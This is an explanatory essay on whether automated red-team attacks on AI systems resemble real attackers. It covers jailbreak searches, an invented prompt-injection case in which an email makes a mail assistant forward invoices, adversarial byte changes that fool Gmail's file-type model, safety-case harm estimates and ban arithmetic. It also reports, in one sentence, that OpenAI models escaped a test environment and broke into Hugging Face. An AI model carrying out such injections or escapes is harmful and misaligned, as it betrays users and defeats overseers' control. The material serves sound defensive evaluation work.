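They also consider the objection that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous. A capability that attackers ignore today may become useful once something else gets cheaper, so broad testing can give early warning. They accept that their list is probably incomplete but reply that researchers with limited time still have to choose what to test. They would be more worried by developments such as a freely available tool that automates the work of a ransomware gang after a break-in. Such a tool could greatly increase the damage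 even if the models' compliance and accuracy on the 100 small tasks stayed the same.

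## How to argue that an automated attack resembles a real one

No attacker described so far ran a search like GPT-Red's against a model's safeguards, so a tester who calls such a search realistic has to justify that description. The evidence needed depends on whether "realistic" means that real attackers use the same method, exploit the same weakness, or achieve the same outcome.

### Same method, same weakness, same outcome

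To show that real attackers use the same method as an automated attack, a tester has to find that method in the attackers' tools or logs. Google found such evidence for ordinary hacking when it recovered exploit_agent from an exposed server.

Attackers can also find the same weakness by a different method. Suppose a search program finds, after 10,000 attempts, an oddly worded email that an assistant mistakes for a message from its developer. A fraudster might find the same weakness in an afternoon by copying the layout of a genuine system notice. To check whether the two attacks share a weakness, the developer can repair the one the program found and replay both attacks. If both fail, they probably relied on the same weakness. If only the program's email fails, the repair may have blocked its wording without fixing the weakness. The repair has to be narrow, because switching off the assistant's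 access to email would stop both attacks even if they relied on different weaknesses.

Two attacks can have the same outcome but use different methods and exploit different weaknesses. A thief could get a customer's passport number through a prompt injection against a company's AI assistant or by phoning the help desk and persuading an employee to read it out, and fixing the assistant would not prevent the phone attack.

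A success rate is the hardest test result to apply to real attackers. It applies only if they use much the same method and resources as the test did, because a different method would have its own success rate.

### Comparing the two attackers point by point

The comparison needs a specific class of attacker, such as people who send fake invoices to small companies and have ordinary accounts on the assistant their victims use. "Malicious actors" is too broad, because they have no particular budget or goal and nobody can check whether a test resembles them. The table covers the parts of a threat model and adds reuse, which is whether one attack has to work on many targets.

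| Point | Evidence of a match | How a mismatch biases the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Records of what these attackers ask for, steal or sell | Too high if the test's goals are easier than theirs, too low if they are harder |
| Access | The attacker can read and change the same things in the public product | Too high if the test allows more |
| Knowledge | The attacker could learn the same facts from documentation, leaks or their own copy | Too high if the test reveals more |
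| Feedback | An ordinary account shows as much after a failed attempt | Too high if the search receives detailed scores |
| Attempts | Account limits, and logs of when such people give up | Too high with a larger attempt budget, too low with a smaller one |
| Cost and skill | Prices of tools, and trials with people of similar background | Too high if the search is beyond their means, too low if people would have ideas the program lacks |
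| Exposure to detection | Tests with monitoring and bans switched on | Too high if failure costs nothing |
| Reuse | Success on targets the attack was not developed on | Too high for an attacker who needs one attack for many targets |

Most tests give the attacker too much help in some ways and too little in others. Without measuring these errors, evaluators can't assume that they cancel out. A search with unlimited queries and no human help could overestimate or underestimate the danger from a patient criminal.

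Researchers often overlook the attacker's goal. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks that their authors or a public catalogue presented as real-world cases. In some, a successful attack would not have given a plausible attacker what they wanted. In others, academics attacked a real product, but it was unclear who else would want to.

To estimate a real attacker's access and attempts, a tester can ask the people who run the systems. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both see the model and send it inputs, which is the access needed for the kind of white-box attack used against image classifiers. The share rises to 34.6% if the attacker doesn't need to see the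 model.

The survey also asked how many queries an outsider could send. The most common answer was none (36.5%). Another 15.6% of participants allowed fewer than 100, about as many set no limit, and only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000. Yet eight of the 11 black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared with these answers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. More than 4.8% of participants allowed enough queries for these attacks, because an attack that needs 500 also works where there is no limit. About 29% allowed at least 100.

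These percentages are from 2023 and don't describe chatbots. The researchers excluded people who said they worked only with systems like ChatGPT, and a public chatbot accepts queries from anybody. A similar survey of companies that deploy AI agents would be more useful now. Its questions could cover who can give the agent text, what an outsider sees afterwards, and how many failed attempts trigger an alarm.

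### The removal test

The comparison shows which of the program's resources a real attacker would lack. The removal test measures how much they matter:

1. Run the attack with everything the laboratory provides and record the success rate.
2. Take away one resource that the named attacker lacks, let the program search again, and measure the new rate.
3. Restore that resource and repeat the step for each of the others.
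4. Take them all away together.

The last step is necessary because one resource can substitute for another. A program that loses access to the model's internal probabilities may make up for it with more queries, and vice versa. Taking away the probabilities or limiting the queries might hardly change the success rate, while doing both could cut it to almost nothing.

To remove internal access, the tester gives the program only what the public product shows its users. The tester also limits queries to the number that the attacker's accounts would allow. Removing the judge's scores takes more care, because the same judge often guides the search and decides whether it succeeded. The tester should replace the judge only during the search, for instance with an open model that the attacker could run, and keep the better judge for the final count.

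If an attack succeeds about as often without a resource, the objection that real attackers lack that resource is much weaker. In the study of twelve defences, for example, the search still usually beat MELON without any information about how the defence worked.

A large drop is harder to interpret, because it may mean that real attackers would fail or only that this program depended on the missing resource. A gradient method, for example, can't run without the model's weights, but other methods can. The tester should therefore let the attacker switch methods at each step, and should report the best result.

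Only taking away the advantages that real attackers lack also tends to make the simulated attacker too weak. A criminal group may lack the model's weights but have six months, a dozen accounts and someone good at writing plausible emails. A fair test would take away access to the weights and then add these advantages.

### Gradients and Gmail

Critics of automated attacks have long objected that "real attackers don't compute gradients," a phrase from the title of a 2022 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues. In slides on the paper, Apruzzese reports that the team searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm caused by AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. The database would not include an attack that fooled a filter without anyone noticing, though. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software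 that detects network intrusions, raises the objection again. It argues that outsiders can't see a deployed model's gradients and can more easily make simple changes without any feedback.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes a product whose gradients anyone could compute. Milad Nasr also led the study of twelve defences. Gmail lacks the resources to run its best malware scanners on every attachment, so it first looks for signs of known malware, then identifies the file's type and sends the file to a scanner for that type. One of the tools it uses to identify the type is Magika, a neural network that reads the first, middle and last 512 bytes. If Magika misidentifies a malicious PDF as another type, the wrong scanner examines it.

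Google had published Magika with its weights, and Gmail was using the same version. The researchers confirmed this by sending files through Gmail. Anyone with an internet connection therefore had white-box access, which is usually a generous assumption about an attacker.

The researchers adapted GCG to change bytes inside a file. In their first experiment, changing five bytes made Magika misidentify about 90% of 1,130 files, but the changes could have damaged the files. They then changed only bytes that don't affect how a file works, such as those in comments. In seven common formats, changing 13 of these bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify files 90% of the time, and with more changes the attack always worked.

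These rates measure how often files are misidentified, but getting malware to a victim takes more than misidentification. To demonstrate the whole attack, the researchers chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs missed and altered it to fool other file-type tools as well. They had to remove ".pdf" from its name because Gmail appeared to send files with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. Gmail delivered the file to the researchers' second account, and it opened normally on one version of Linux. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the victim to restore the ending. The demonstration proves that the whole attack is possible but doesn't measure how often it would succeed.

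Nasr and colleagues also carried out part of a removal test by withholding the exact Magika weights that Gmail uses, so the attacker had to train a substitute from the public code. With ten bytes changed, attacks developed on one substitute worked 35% of the time. Attacks developed on several substitutes did better, and with enough substitutes they came close to the original rate. Hiding which parts of a file Magika reads also lowered the success rate at first, but an attacker who trained thousands of substitutes could still exceed 90%.

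Google then deployed a stronger defence, which scrambles the file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. An attacker with 512 substitutes who changed 50 bytes succeeded only about 20% of the time. However, the number of changed bytes is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. The researchers acknowledge that malware authors can rewrite most of a file. Changing many bytes at random can fool even the defended model.

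The researchers do not report how well the attack on the original Magika works without gradients. In an appendix, they assume that an attacker could make random changes and keep the best ones, much as GCG does. Their answer to the objection is therefore partly an argument that gradients were freely available and that misleading Magika looked easier than disguising malware from a specialised scanner. They have no evidence that criminals did this.

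There is a stronger argument that the automated attack exploits the same weakness as earlier manual ones. People had already fooled simpler file-type detectors by hand, for instance by putting another format's header at the start of a file. The program that opened the file skipped the header, but the detector used it to identify the file's type. Both methods work because the scanner and the victim's computer treat the file as different types.

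### When the attacker has to practise on a substitute

An attacker who can't get the target's weights may practise on another model and hope that the attack transfers. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, list three things such an attacker may get wrong: the source of the training data, the model's architecture, and the balance of the training data between categories. Each may match the target or not, which gives eight scenarios, ranging from the easiest, where all three match, to the hardest, where none do. Attackers usually don't know which scenario they are in.

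To compare attack scenarios, researchers trained 72 image classifiers on three tasks, such as telling cats from dogs. They used images collected separately from Google and Bing, three architectures and four class balances. Seven mathematical attacks, most of them based on gradients, transferred much better between models with the same architecture than between models with different ones, where they had little success.

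Alecci and colleagues also tried six simple alterations that need no model, such as blurring a picture or covering part of it with a black square. These beat the mathematical attacks in 24% to 30% of comparisons, depending on the task, mostly when the architectures differed. An attacker with a poor substitute might therefore do as well with a black square as with a gradient method. A removal test that kept the gradient method throughout would not show this.

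The classifiers were small and had only two categories, so the results are weak evidence about language models. Among language models, attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's contest often worked on other models too. But the scenarios are a good template for testing agents. An attacker who practises on her own copy of an agent may have the wrong model, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools or filters. Each of these four can be right or wrong, which gives 16 scenarios. A tester who can't run them all could at least measure the easiest, the hardest and the one that best fits the named attacker.

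### Is strange text implausible?

Gradient methods often produce gibberish, but a real attacker might still send it. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) limits how strange an attack's text may be and counts the computation needed to produce it.

They measure strangeness with pairs of neighbouring tokens. From a collection of books, web pages, code and other text containing a trillion tokens, they estimate how often token b follows token a:

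P(b | a) = (number of times a is followed by b) / (number of times a occurs)

They add one to each count, so a pair that never occurs in the collection still gets a small probability. Eight tokens in a row contain seven pairs, with probabilities P₁ to P₇. The *perplexity* of those eight tokens is

(1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × ... × 1/P₇)^(1/7)

An attack counts only if its perplexity stays below 38,276 in each stretch of eight tokens, a limit that 99.9% of ordinary text meets. If every token has a 1 in 100 chance of following the one before, the perplexity is 100. A stretch would exceed the limit if each of its seven pairs of adjacent tokens had a probability of 1 in 100,000. One extremely rare pair among six common ones could pass, because the formula averages over all seven.

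On ten open models, the limit stopped almost all the original attacks by GCG and by PRS, a search that makes random substitutions and keeps those that bring the model closer to complying. Boreiko and colleagues then changed both programs to consider only substitutions that met the limit. PRS's average success rate fell from 89% without the limit to 82% with it, and GCG's fell from 28% to 24%. PAIR, which writes fluent prompts, scored 13% either way. Most of PRS's success therefore didn't depend on extremely strange text. PRS also didn't need the model's weights, which only GCG required among the five attacks tested.

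The limit also increased the computation needed, though not by much. For 50 requests to a version of Llama 2, the median attack by PRS took 3.4 × 10^16 arithmetic operations without the limit and 5.2 × 10^16 with it. On the data-centre chip in the earlier *Claudini* example, the longer attack would take about three minutes and cost about 14 cents. The limit lowered PRS's success rate on those requests from 90% to 62%, and a stricter limit, which only 95% of ordinary text meets, lowered it to about 25%.

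Perplexity is a good model of one real obstacle, a filter that rejects strange text, and it puts different attacks under the same constraint. It is a much poorer guide to what an attacker would plausibly send. When the researchers translated 300 harmful requests into other languages, the filter rejected 68.7% of them in Finnish, 29.0% in German and none in Korean, compared with 0.3% of the English originals. A Finn writing in Finnish is no less plausible than an American writing in English, but the text collection was officially all English.

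Attackers do not have to write their own text. Anyone can paste gibberish from a forum into a chatbot, and strange text hidden in a web page may reach an agent without a person ever seeing it. Fluent text can also be implausible as an attack, if finding it took 100,000 queries or access that no outsider has. Fluency is therefore a less useful test of plausibility than who could have obtained the text and who or what would inspect it before it reaches the model.

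### Threat-led testing in European finance

Banks also need tests that resemble real attacks, and European regulators have a procedure for designing them. In *threat-led penetration testing*, professional testers attack a bank's live systems using the methods of groups that might target it. Under EU law, as Regulation Tomorrow (2025), a legal news site, explains, financial firms have to do this at least every three years. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), from the European Central Bank, sets out the main steps:

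1. An intelligence company studies the bank and the groups that may attack it, including their motives and usual methods.
2. A small team at the bank chooses at least three scenarios. Between them, these cover disrupted services, altered data and leaked information.
3. The testers write a plan that names the attacker they will imitate in each scenario, its goals and the methods they may use.
4. They attack for at least 12 weeks. The bank's security staff don't know about the test, so it also shows whether they notice.

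If a laboratory searches for attacks before defining the attacker, it could probably think of some attacker who fits whatever it found. AI developers could prevent this by writing down the attacker's goal, access and budget before the search begins.

The framework also accounts for the advantages criminals have over testers. Criminals may prepare for months and ignore the law, while testers have deadlines. If they get stuck, the bank can give them a "leg-up", such as access to its internal network, which the testers record. Readers of the report can then see which steps the testers managed alone. A report on an automated attack could likewise list access to the model's probabilities or the judge's scores as a leg-up.

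Testing based on intelligence is backward-looking because it starts from groups that somebody has already noticed. The ECB partly allows for this by letting one of the three scenarios use methods that nobody has yet seen but that the intelligence company expects, and by letting testers combine techniques from different groups. Even so, a three-year interval would be far too long for AI systems, whose attackers get better tools whenever a strong open model comes out. Testers would also have much less intelligence to start from, since AI companies publish only some of the attacks they detect. A few campaigns against one bank don't produce a success rate, so this kind of test complements repeated automated attacks but can't replace them.

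### A prompt injection worked through

This example and its numbers are invented. A gang emails small companies whose staff use a popular AI assistant to sort their mail. The gang wants the assistant to forward recent invoices, so that it can change the bank details to its own and send the copies to the companies' customers. In a laboratory test with 100 simulated companies, a search program writes a separate email for each and succeeds against 80.

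| Point | Laboratory test | Gang |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The assistant forwards an invoice | Customers pay the altered invoices |
| Access | One incoming email | One incoming email |
| Knowledge | The user's exact request | Only that staff use the assistant |
| Feedback | The model's probabilities and a judge's scores | What the assistant does in the gang's own account |
| Attempts | 500 for each company | Hundreds in its own accounts, one or two for each victim |
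| Cost and skill | Researchers and a computing budget | Experience of fraud, and tools it can buy or copy |
| Exposure to detection | None | Mail filters, account bans and suspicious staff |
| Reuse | A new email for each company | One email for thousands of companies |

The program and the gang match only in their access. The gang can still rehearse without the judge by opening an account and checking whether the assistant forwards a test invoice. The tester therefore lets the program keep several hundred attempts in a practice account and removes its other advantages in stages, running a new search each time.

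| Conditions, each added to those above | Companies where the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| Original test | 80 of 100 |
| No probabilities or judge's scores during the search | 68 of 100 |
| One email for all companies, with the users' requests unknown | 30 of 100 |
| Mail filters and the assistant's own filters switched on | 12 of 100 |

The detailed scores matter fairly little. The largest drop, from 68 to 30, came when the program could no longer tailor each email to one company. Tailoring is impractical for a gang that writes to thousands, but a gang that targets a single rich company could do it if it learned how the staff use the assistant. For that gang, the tester should skip the third row and measure tailored emails with the filters on.

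Twelve successes at only 100 companies are consistent with a true rate of about 7% to 20%. The rate also applies only where staff ask the assistant to process the email. If the gang writes to 1,000 companies and staff at half of them do so, it can expect about 60 successes. If the provider notices the campaign and blocks it after 300 emails, the expected number falls to 18. Neither figure measures how many customers would pay an altered invoice.

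The developer could find out whether cruder attacks exploit the same weakness by repairing the fault and replaying some handwritten injections along with the program's email. Evidence that gangs use the same method would have to come from their own tools or messages, and the searches of the public web found few attempts to steal data by any kind of injection. The test therefore supports the claim that if a gang ran this search from its own account, it could get invoices from roughly one in eight of the companies whose assistants process its email.

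## Which red-team results should change which decisions

In the hypothetical invoice test, the search program succeeded against 80 companies in the laboratory and 12 under the gang's conditions. Any one of the 80 emails justifies a repair if it works again when resent, even if no gang could have written it. But the 80 successes would be a poor reason to withdraw the assistant from sale, because that decision depends on how much harm gangs would do.

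| Decision | What the developer needs to know | Results that help |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to repair a flaw | Whether the flaw exists | One success that someone can reproduce |
| Which of two defences to use | Which is harder to beat | Success rates under strong attacks adapted to each defence, with equal attempts and the same judge |
| Whether to release a model | How much harm plausible attackers would do with it | The effort needed to get past the safeguards, combined with estimates of who would try |
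| How to set bans and monitoring | How many attempts attackers need and how visible they are | Attempts before success, attempts before detection, and false alarms among ordinary users |

### Repairs and comparisons

How realistic an attack is matters for repairs mainly when a developer can't fix every flaw at once and has to choose which to fix first. A successful attack also stays useful after the repair. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September, the company reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing to check that they no longer work.

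Old attacks are much less useful for comparing models. OpenAI also tested Astra and its predecessors on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which GPT-Red and similar programs had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra refused more often, but OpenAI points out that the earlier models were expected to score lower. The choice of prompts alone can produce such a gap. Suppose two equally robust models each fail independently against 10% of 1,000 attacks. If the testers keep only the 100 attacks that beat the old model, the old model will refuse none of them and the new one will refuse about 90%.

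OpenAI's other jailbreak test allows a fairer comparison. Its attacking programs adapt over several turns of conversation and were not used in Astra's training. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. Both tests used the model without the product's filters, so neither estimates how often a customer could jailbreak the product.

*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the company Scale AI, advises testing safeguards separately as well as together. If two filters miss the same attacks, the developer gains no extra protection from running both.

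### The AI Security Institute's principles

To decide on a release, a developer has to combine many such results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions.
2. List the safeguards planned for the deployed system.
3. Gather evidence that they work, and have outsiders either collect it or assess it.
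4. Plan regular retests, because people keep finding new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and show the reasoning to outsiders who can criticise it.

In the first step, a developer turns its rules for users into requirements for itself. For example, "Users may not carry out cyberattacks" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks". A successful attack then counts as the developer's failure as well as the user's.

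For the second step, the Institute sorts safeguards by what they do. *System safeguards*, such as filters, stop people who have access to the model from getting harmful help. *Access safeguards*, such as identity checks, keep attackers out, and *maintenance safeguards*, such as quick repairs, keep the other safeguards effective. A typical automated test measures only system safeguards, so a developer who relies mainly on identity checks would learn little from the test's attack success rate.

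The five steps don't include a pass mark. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, researchers at the AI Security Institute ask what testers should measure and what threshold would make a given level of risk acceptable. They also helped write a worked answer.

### From red-team effort to expected harm

That answer is a complete safety case for an imaginary developer, which *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out claim by claim. Without safeguards, the developer's model could help people cause large-scale harm. A developer whose model lacks this ability can make a simpler argument, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) calls an *inability safety case*. Jailbreaks matter much less for such a model, because they can't extract abilities it doesn't have.

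The attacker in the example is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on a project to cause the harm. Clymer and colleagues call the whole project an "attempt", but it is called a "project" here to avoid confusion with single tries at a jailbreak.

The developer goes from red-teaming to an estimate of harm in five steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what novices would need to ask.
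2. Red-teamers try to get the requests answered, and the developer records how many each person has fulfilled after a given time. An answer scores 1 if it is as helpful as one from the model without safeguards.
3. Another team measures how long it takes to get around a ban. The developer adds this time to a red-teamer's total whenever the system would have banned them.
4. The developer combines the results into a curve of requests fulfilled against time, and extends it to longer efforts.
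5. A mathematical model converts the extra time into expected harm.

The red-teamers keep their accounts during the main test because repeatedly losing them would reduce the time they spend looking for jailbreaks and make the results more erratic.

For the last step, suppose a novice can use the answers to Q requests a day. Without safeguards, r requests take r/Q days. Getting them past the safeguards takes a further E(r) days. If p_pre(t) is the chance that a project of t days succeeds without safeguards and p_post(t) is the chance with them, then

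p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The novice eventually gets the same help, but some novices give up first. The expected harm per year is

projects per year × average chance of success × damage per success

where the average takes account of how long different novices persist. To find out how much harm the AI adds, the developer subtracts the harm expected if nobody had released the model.

In this invented example, 100 novices start a project each year. Evading the safeguards doubles the time each project takes, and no project can be finished in two weeks, even without safeguards.

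| Time before giving up | Novices | Success without the AI | Success with the AI, no safeguards | Success with the AI and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 2 months | 30 | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| 4 months | 10 | 3% | 15% | 6% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.6 | 4.5 | 1.2 |

The AI adds 3.9 successes a year without safeguards and 0.6 with them, on top of the 0.6 that would have happened anyway. The safeguards prevent most of the added harm even though a novice who is patient enough can always get past them. The calculation doesn't include the success rate of a single jailbreak attempt, because what matters is how long it takes to get useful answers.

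If somebody published a universal jailbreak, expected successes in this example would climb from 1.2 towards 4.5 a year, but not immediately, because the projects take months. Clymer and colleagues simulated such a leak with their own illustrative values, and the risk took three months to pass the developer's limit. The developer in their simulation keeps testing after release and commits to strengthening the safeguards or restricting access within one month of a warning. That response would be soon enough here, but much too late for a harm that takes days. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is hard to justify where a few answers are enough to do serious damage.

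The safety case also needs several claims that the calculation assumes: that the AI adds no comparable risk by another route, that it behaves in tests as it does in use, and that the safeguards will stay in place. The red-teamers must be more capable than the average novice and motivated to succeed. The developer therefore pays them well for successes, chooses people who own no shares in the company, and lets them buy jailbreaks on black markets as a novice could.

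Even so, much of the evidence is expert judgement, including the estimates of how many projects there are and how long people persist. Doubling the assumed number of projects doubles the estimated harm, whatever the red team finds. Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs. Considering only novices would also be hard to defend for hacking, where Google has found experienced groups using AI. The calculation is useful mainly because critics can see which assumption they disagree with and recalculate the result, which they can't do with an attack success rate alone.

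### Testing the model or the whole system

Wang and colleagues want researchers to focus less on whether a model can be made to say something forbidden and more on whether a deployed system lets people do harm. They define the system as the product together with its users, monitoring and staff. A provider can ban a user who keeps asking for malware, or block a new jailbreak before many people have copied it. A test that sends unlimited, undisguised queries to a closed model leaves out both responses.

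Someone who has a model's weights can usually remove its refusals with a little further training, so they don't need a carefully optimised jailbreak. A low success rate for gradient attacks on an open model is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe to release.

We can't trust an attack success rate without knowing how the testers behaved, because adding 99 failed jailbreaks to one success lowers the rate from 100% to 1% without any change in the model.

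A defender of worst-case testing can reply that monitoring only helps if it detects the attack, and that the monitor is often another model that attackers can fool. Wang and colleagues accept much of this and want red teams to attack the monitor too. They also grant that tests with full access to the weights may help a developer make a closed model more robust. They limit their case for bans and quick repairs to harms that build up over many responses. If a single answer could contribute to a catastrophe, banning the user afterwards is too late.

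Clymer and colleagues combine the two approaches. They model the attacker as a realistic novice, but let their red-teamers choose the easiest requests first and submit an answer for grading every five minutes. A real novice would need the answers in a particular order and might lose weeks by acting on a wrong one. These advantages make the risk estimate more cautious without giving the red team powers that no novice could have, such as access to the weights of a closed model.

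### Attempts, bans and extra accounts

The value of a ban depends on how many attempts an attacker needs and how many accounts they have. Suppose each jailbreak attempt has an independent 0.2% chance of working. The chance of at least one success is about 1% for someone who tries five times and about 98% for someone who tries 2,000 times.

Now suppose each failed attempt carries a 1% risk that the provider bans the account. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and b the chance of a ban after a failure. An attempt leads to success with probability p and to a ban with probability (1 − p)b. Otherwise nothing happens and the attacker tries again. Attempts where nothing happens only delay the result, so the chance of succeeding before a ban is

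p / (p + (1 − p)b) = 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.998 × 0.01) ≈ 17%

The account lasts about 83 attempts on average. An attacker who uses ten accounts in turn succeeds with probability 1 − 0.833^10, or about 84%.

The table shows what happens if the developer improves one safeguard at a time. The casual attacker stops after five attempts, while the persistent ones continue until they succeed or run out of accounts.

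| Safeguards | Casual, one account | Persistent, one account | Persistent, ten accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.0% | 17% | 84% |
| Jailbreak works half as often | 0.5% | 9% | 61% |
| Risk of a ban rises to 5% per failure | 0.9% | 4% | 32% |
| A ban on one account closes all ten | 1.0% | 17% | 17% |

Bans barely affect casual attackers, who have usually left before they would be banned. The developer can do more about them by making the model or its filters harder to jailbreak. Frequent bans work best against a persistent attacker with one account, but if the attacker has ten, linking accounts that belong to the same person works best. Bans have no effect on someone who runs an open or stolen model on their own computer, and the 98% still applies to that attacker.

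The right level of b also depends on how it affects ordinary users. If a stricter rule wrongly suspends an ordinary user after one message in 10,000, a person who sends 1,000 messages a year has nearly a 10% chance of being suspended that year. The developer needs this false-alarm rate as well as the red team's results, and can measure it only on ordinary traffic.

These calculations assume that attackers learn nothing from failure. If each failure instead adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance that the next attempt succeeds, so that the tenth has a 2% chance, the persistent attacker with one account and the original 1% risk of a ban succeeds about 77% of the time instead of 17%. An attacker who first practises on an open model may gain much of that skill without risking the account.

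The assumption can also fail in the other direction, because some requests may never succeed however often an attacker repeats them. Testers can tell these cases apart by reporting success separately for the first attempt, the tenth, the hundredth and so on, with monitoring switched on.

An attack success rate near 0.2% is plausible. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted GPT-Red's indirect prompt injections 99.79% of the time per query, up from 96.23%, so about 0.21% succeeded. If an injection planted on a web page worked as often as GPT-Red's average attack and 100,000 agents read it, about 210 would follow it. The attacker has no account to ban, so the developer would do better to find and block the page.

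### How developers' frameworks name attackers

In documents usually called safety frameworks, AI companies describe the dangers that would make them restrict or withhold a model. Twelve companies published such frameworks after a 2024 international summit in Seoul. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains, new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies to account, so the way the frameworks describe attackers also matters to people outside the companies.

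Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines misuse as "threat actors" using critical capabilities of deployed or stolen models to cause harm. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as a chemical or biological attack, and identifies scenarios that could lead to them.

OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for what a model can do. One way a model can reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity is by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. This criterion describes the model's ability, regardless of who uses it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names "malicious actors" in its discussion of safeguards and, as a separate danger, the model acting without authorisation.

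These labels are much broader than Clymer's novice with less than $30,000. Nobody can tell from "threat actor" whether a test should allow five attempts or 2,000, or one account or ten. Companies may describe attackers in more detail in their internal threat models. The Institute's first step would have them specify the attacker alongside the requirement, so an outsider could check whether the red team had tested against that attacker.

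### What restricting Astra changed

OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. It planned to offer Astra widely but limit the most advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers at first. Access would then expand through Daybreak Blue, part of a programme for approved defenders. *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the programme checks applicants' identities, monitors their use and requires legal declarations. From September it also requires individual accounts to use hardware security keys, small devices needed to log in, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* (2026).

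An attacker with an ordinary account still has to jailbreak the public version. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts OpenAI considers high-risk. In the account example, this would make p fall after suspicious attempts, which could offset some of what the attacker learns from them.

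An attacker with an approved account may not need a jailbreak. In OpenAI's figures for the previous generation of models, the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests for things like bypassing a login, and the same model completed 2% through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through a more restricted tier called Daybreak Red, completed 95%. An attacker making those requests would therefore have gained far more from stealing a Red account than a Blue one.

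The restriction therefore changes what a realistic test involves. OpenAI still needs to test the public version with automated jailbreaks. For the restricted version, testers should also try things that a program that only writes prompts can't do, such as passing the identity check with false papers, taking over an approved customer's computer, or seeing how long an approved customer could misuse the model before anyone noticed. The restriction also makes the ten-account attack harder, since someone who loses an approved account has to pass the checks again under another name.

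Approved customers are still a large group. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, and that Red customers began receiving a newer specialised model in November. It also cites complaints that the limits on Daybreak Blue disadvantage defenders against attackers who use open models with their safeguards removed. Restricting Astra mostly inconveniences defenders if those open models are good enough for the attacker's purpose, but if Astra can do things those models can't, the restriction delays attackers until open models catch up.

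### Dismissing a threat and overreacting to one

A developer can dismiss a result as unrealistic and be wrong, or spend money on an attack that nobody would have carried out. To compare the two mistakes, let q be the chance that attackers will use the weakness, L the loss if they do, and C the cost of a safeguard that would stop them. The safeguard is worth having if

q × L > C

Suppose L is $2 million. A repair that costs $20,000 is worthwhile if q is above 1%, so a developer who believes an attack is very unlikely can still be right to make the repair. A filter that costs $5 million a year in lost business isn't worthwhile at any q if this is the only attack it stops that year. When a repair is cheap, it's often not worth arguing about whether the attack is realistic, because the argument may cost more than the repair.

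For a harm like a pandemic, L is so large that almost any q seems to justify almost any safeguard. But Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious tests may "cry wolf" and burden companies for no benefit. Some of the burden also falls on people the safeguards are meant to protect. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio says the staff responding to the break-in couldn't use the most advanced models. He thinks Daybreak Blue closes that gap. Since defenders and attackers often ask the same questions, a filter tuned only on red-team successes will tend to block both.

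Wrongly dismissing a result is most dangerous when the harm is fast or irreversible. If attackers would need months and the developer would notice them, as in the Clymer simulation, the developer can postpone an expensive repair until there are signs that attackers are exploiting the flaw. Waiting would be reckless with a prompt injection that could empty thousands of mailboxes in an afternoon.

A developer that dismisses a red-team result as unrealistic should also record a specific reason that could change. If the reason is that the search needs $10,000 of computing, the developer can rerun it whenever a stronger open model comes out. If the reason is that attackers would need approved accounts, the developer should reconsider the result after the first such account is stolen. If the developer writes only that "no real attacker would do this," colleagues won't know what to watch for.
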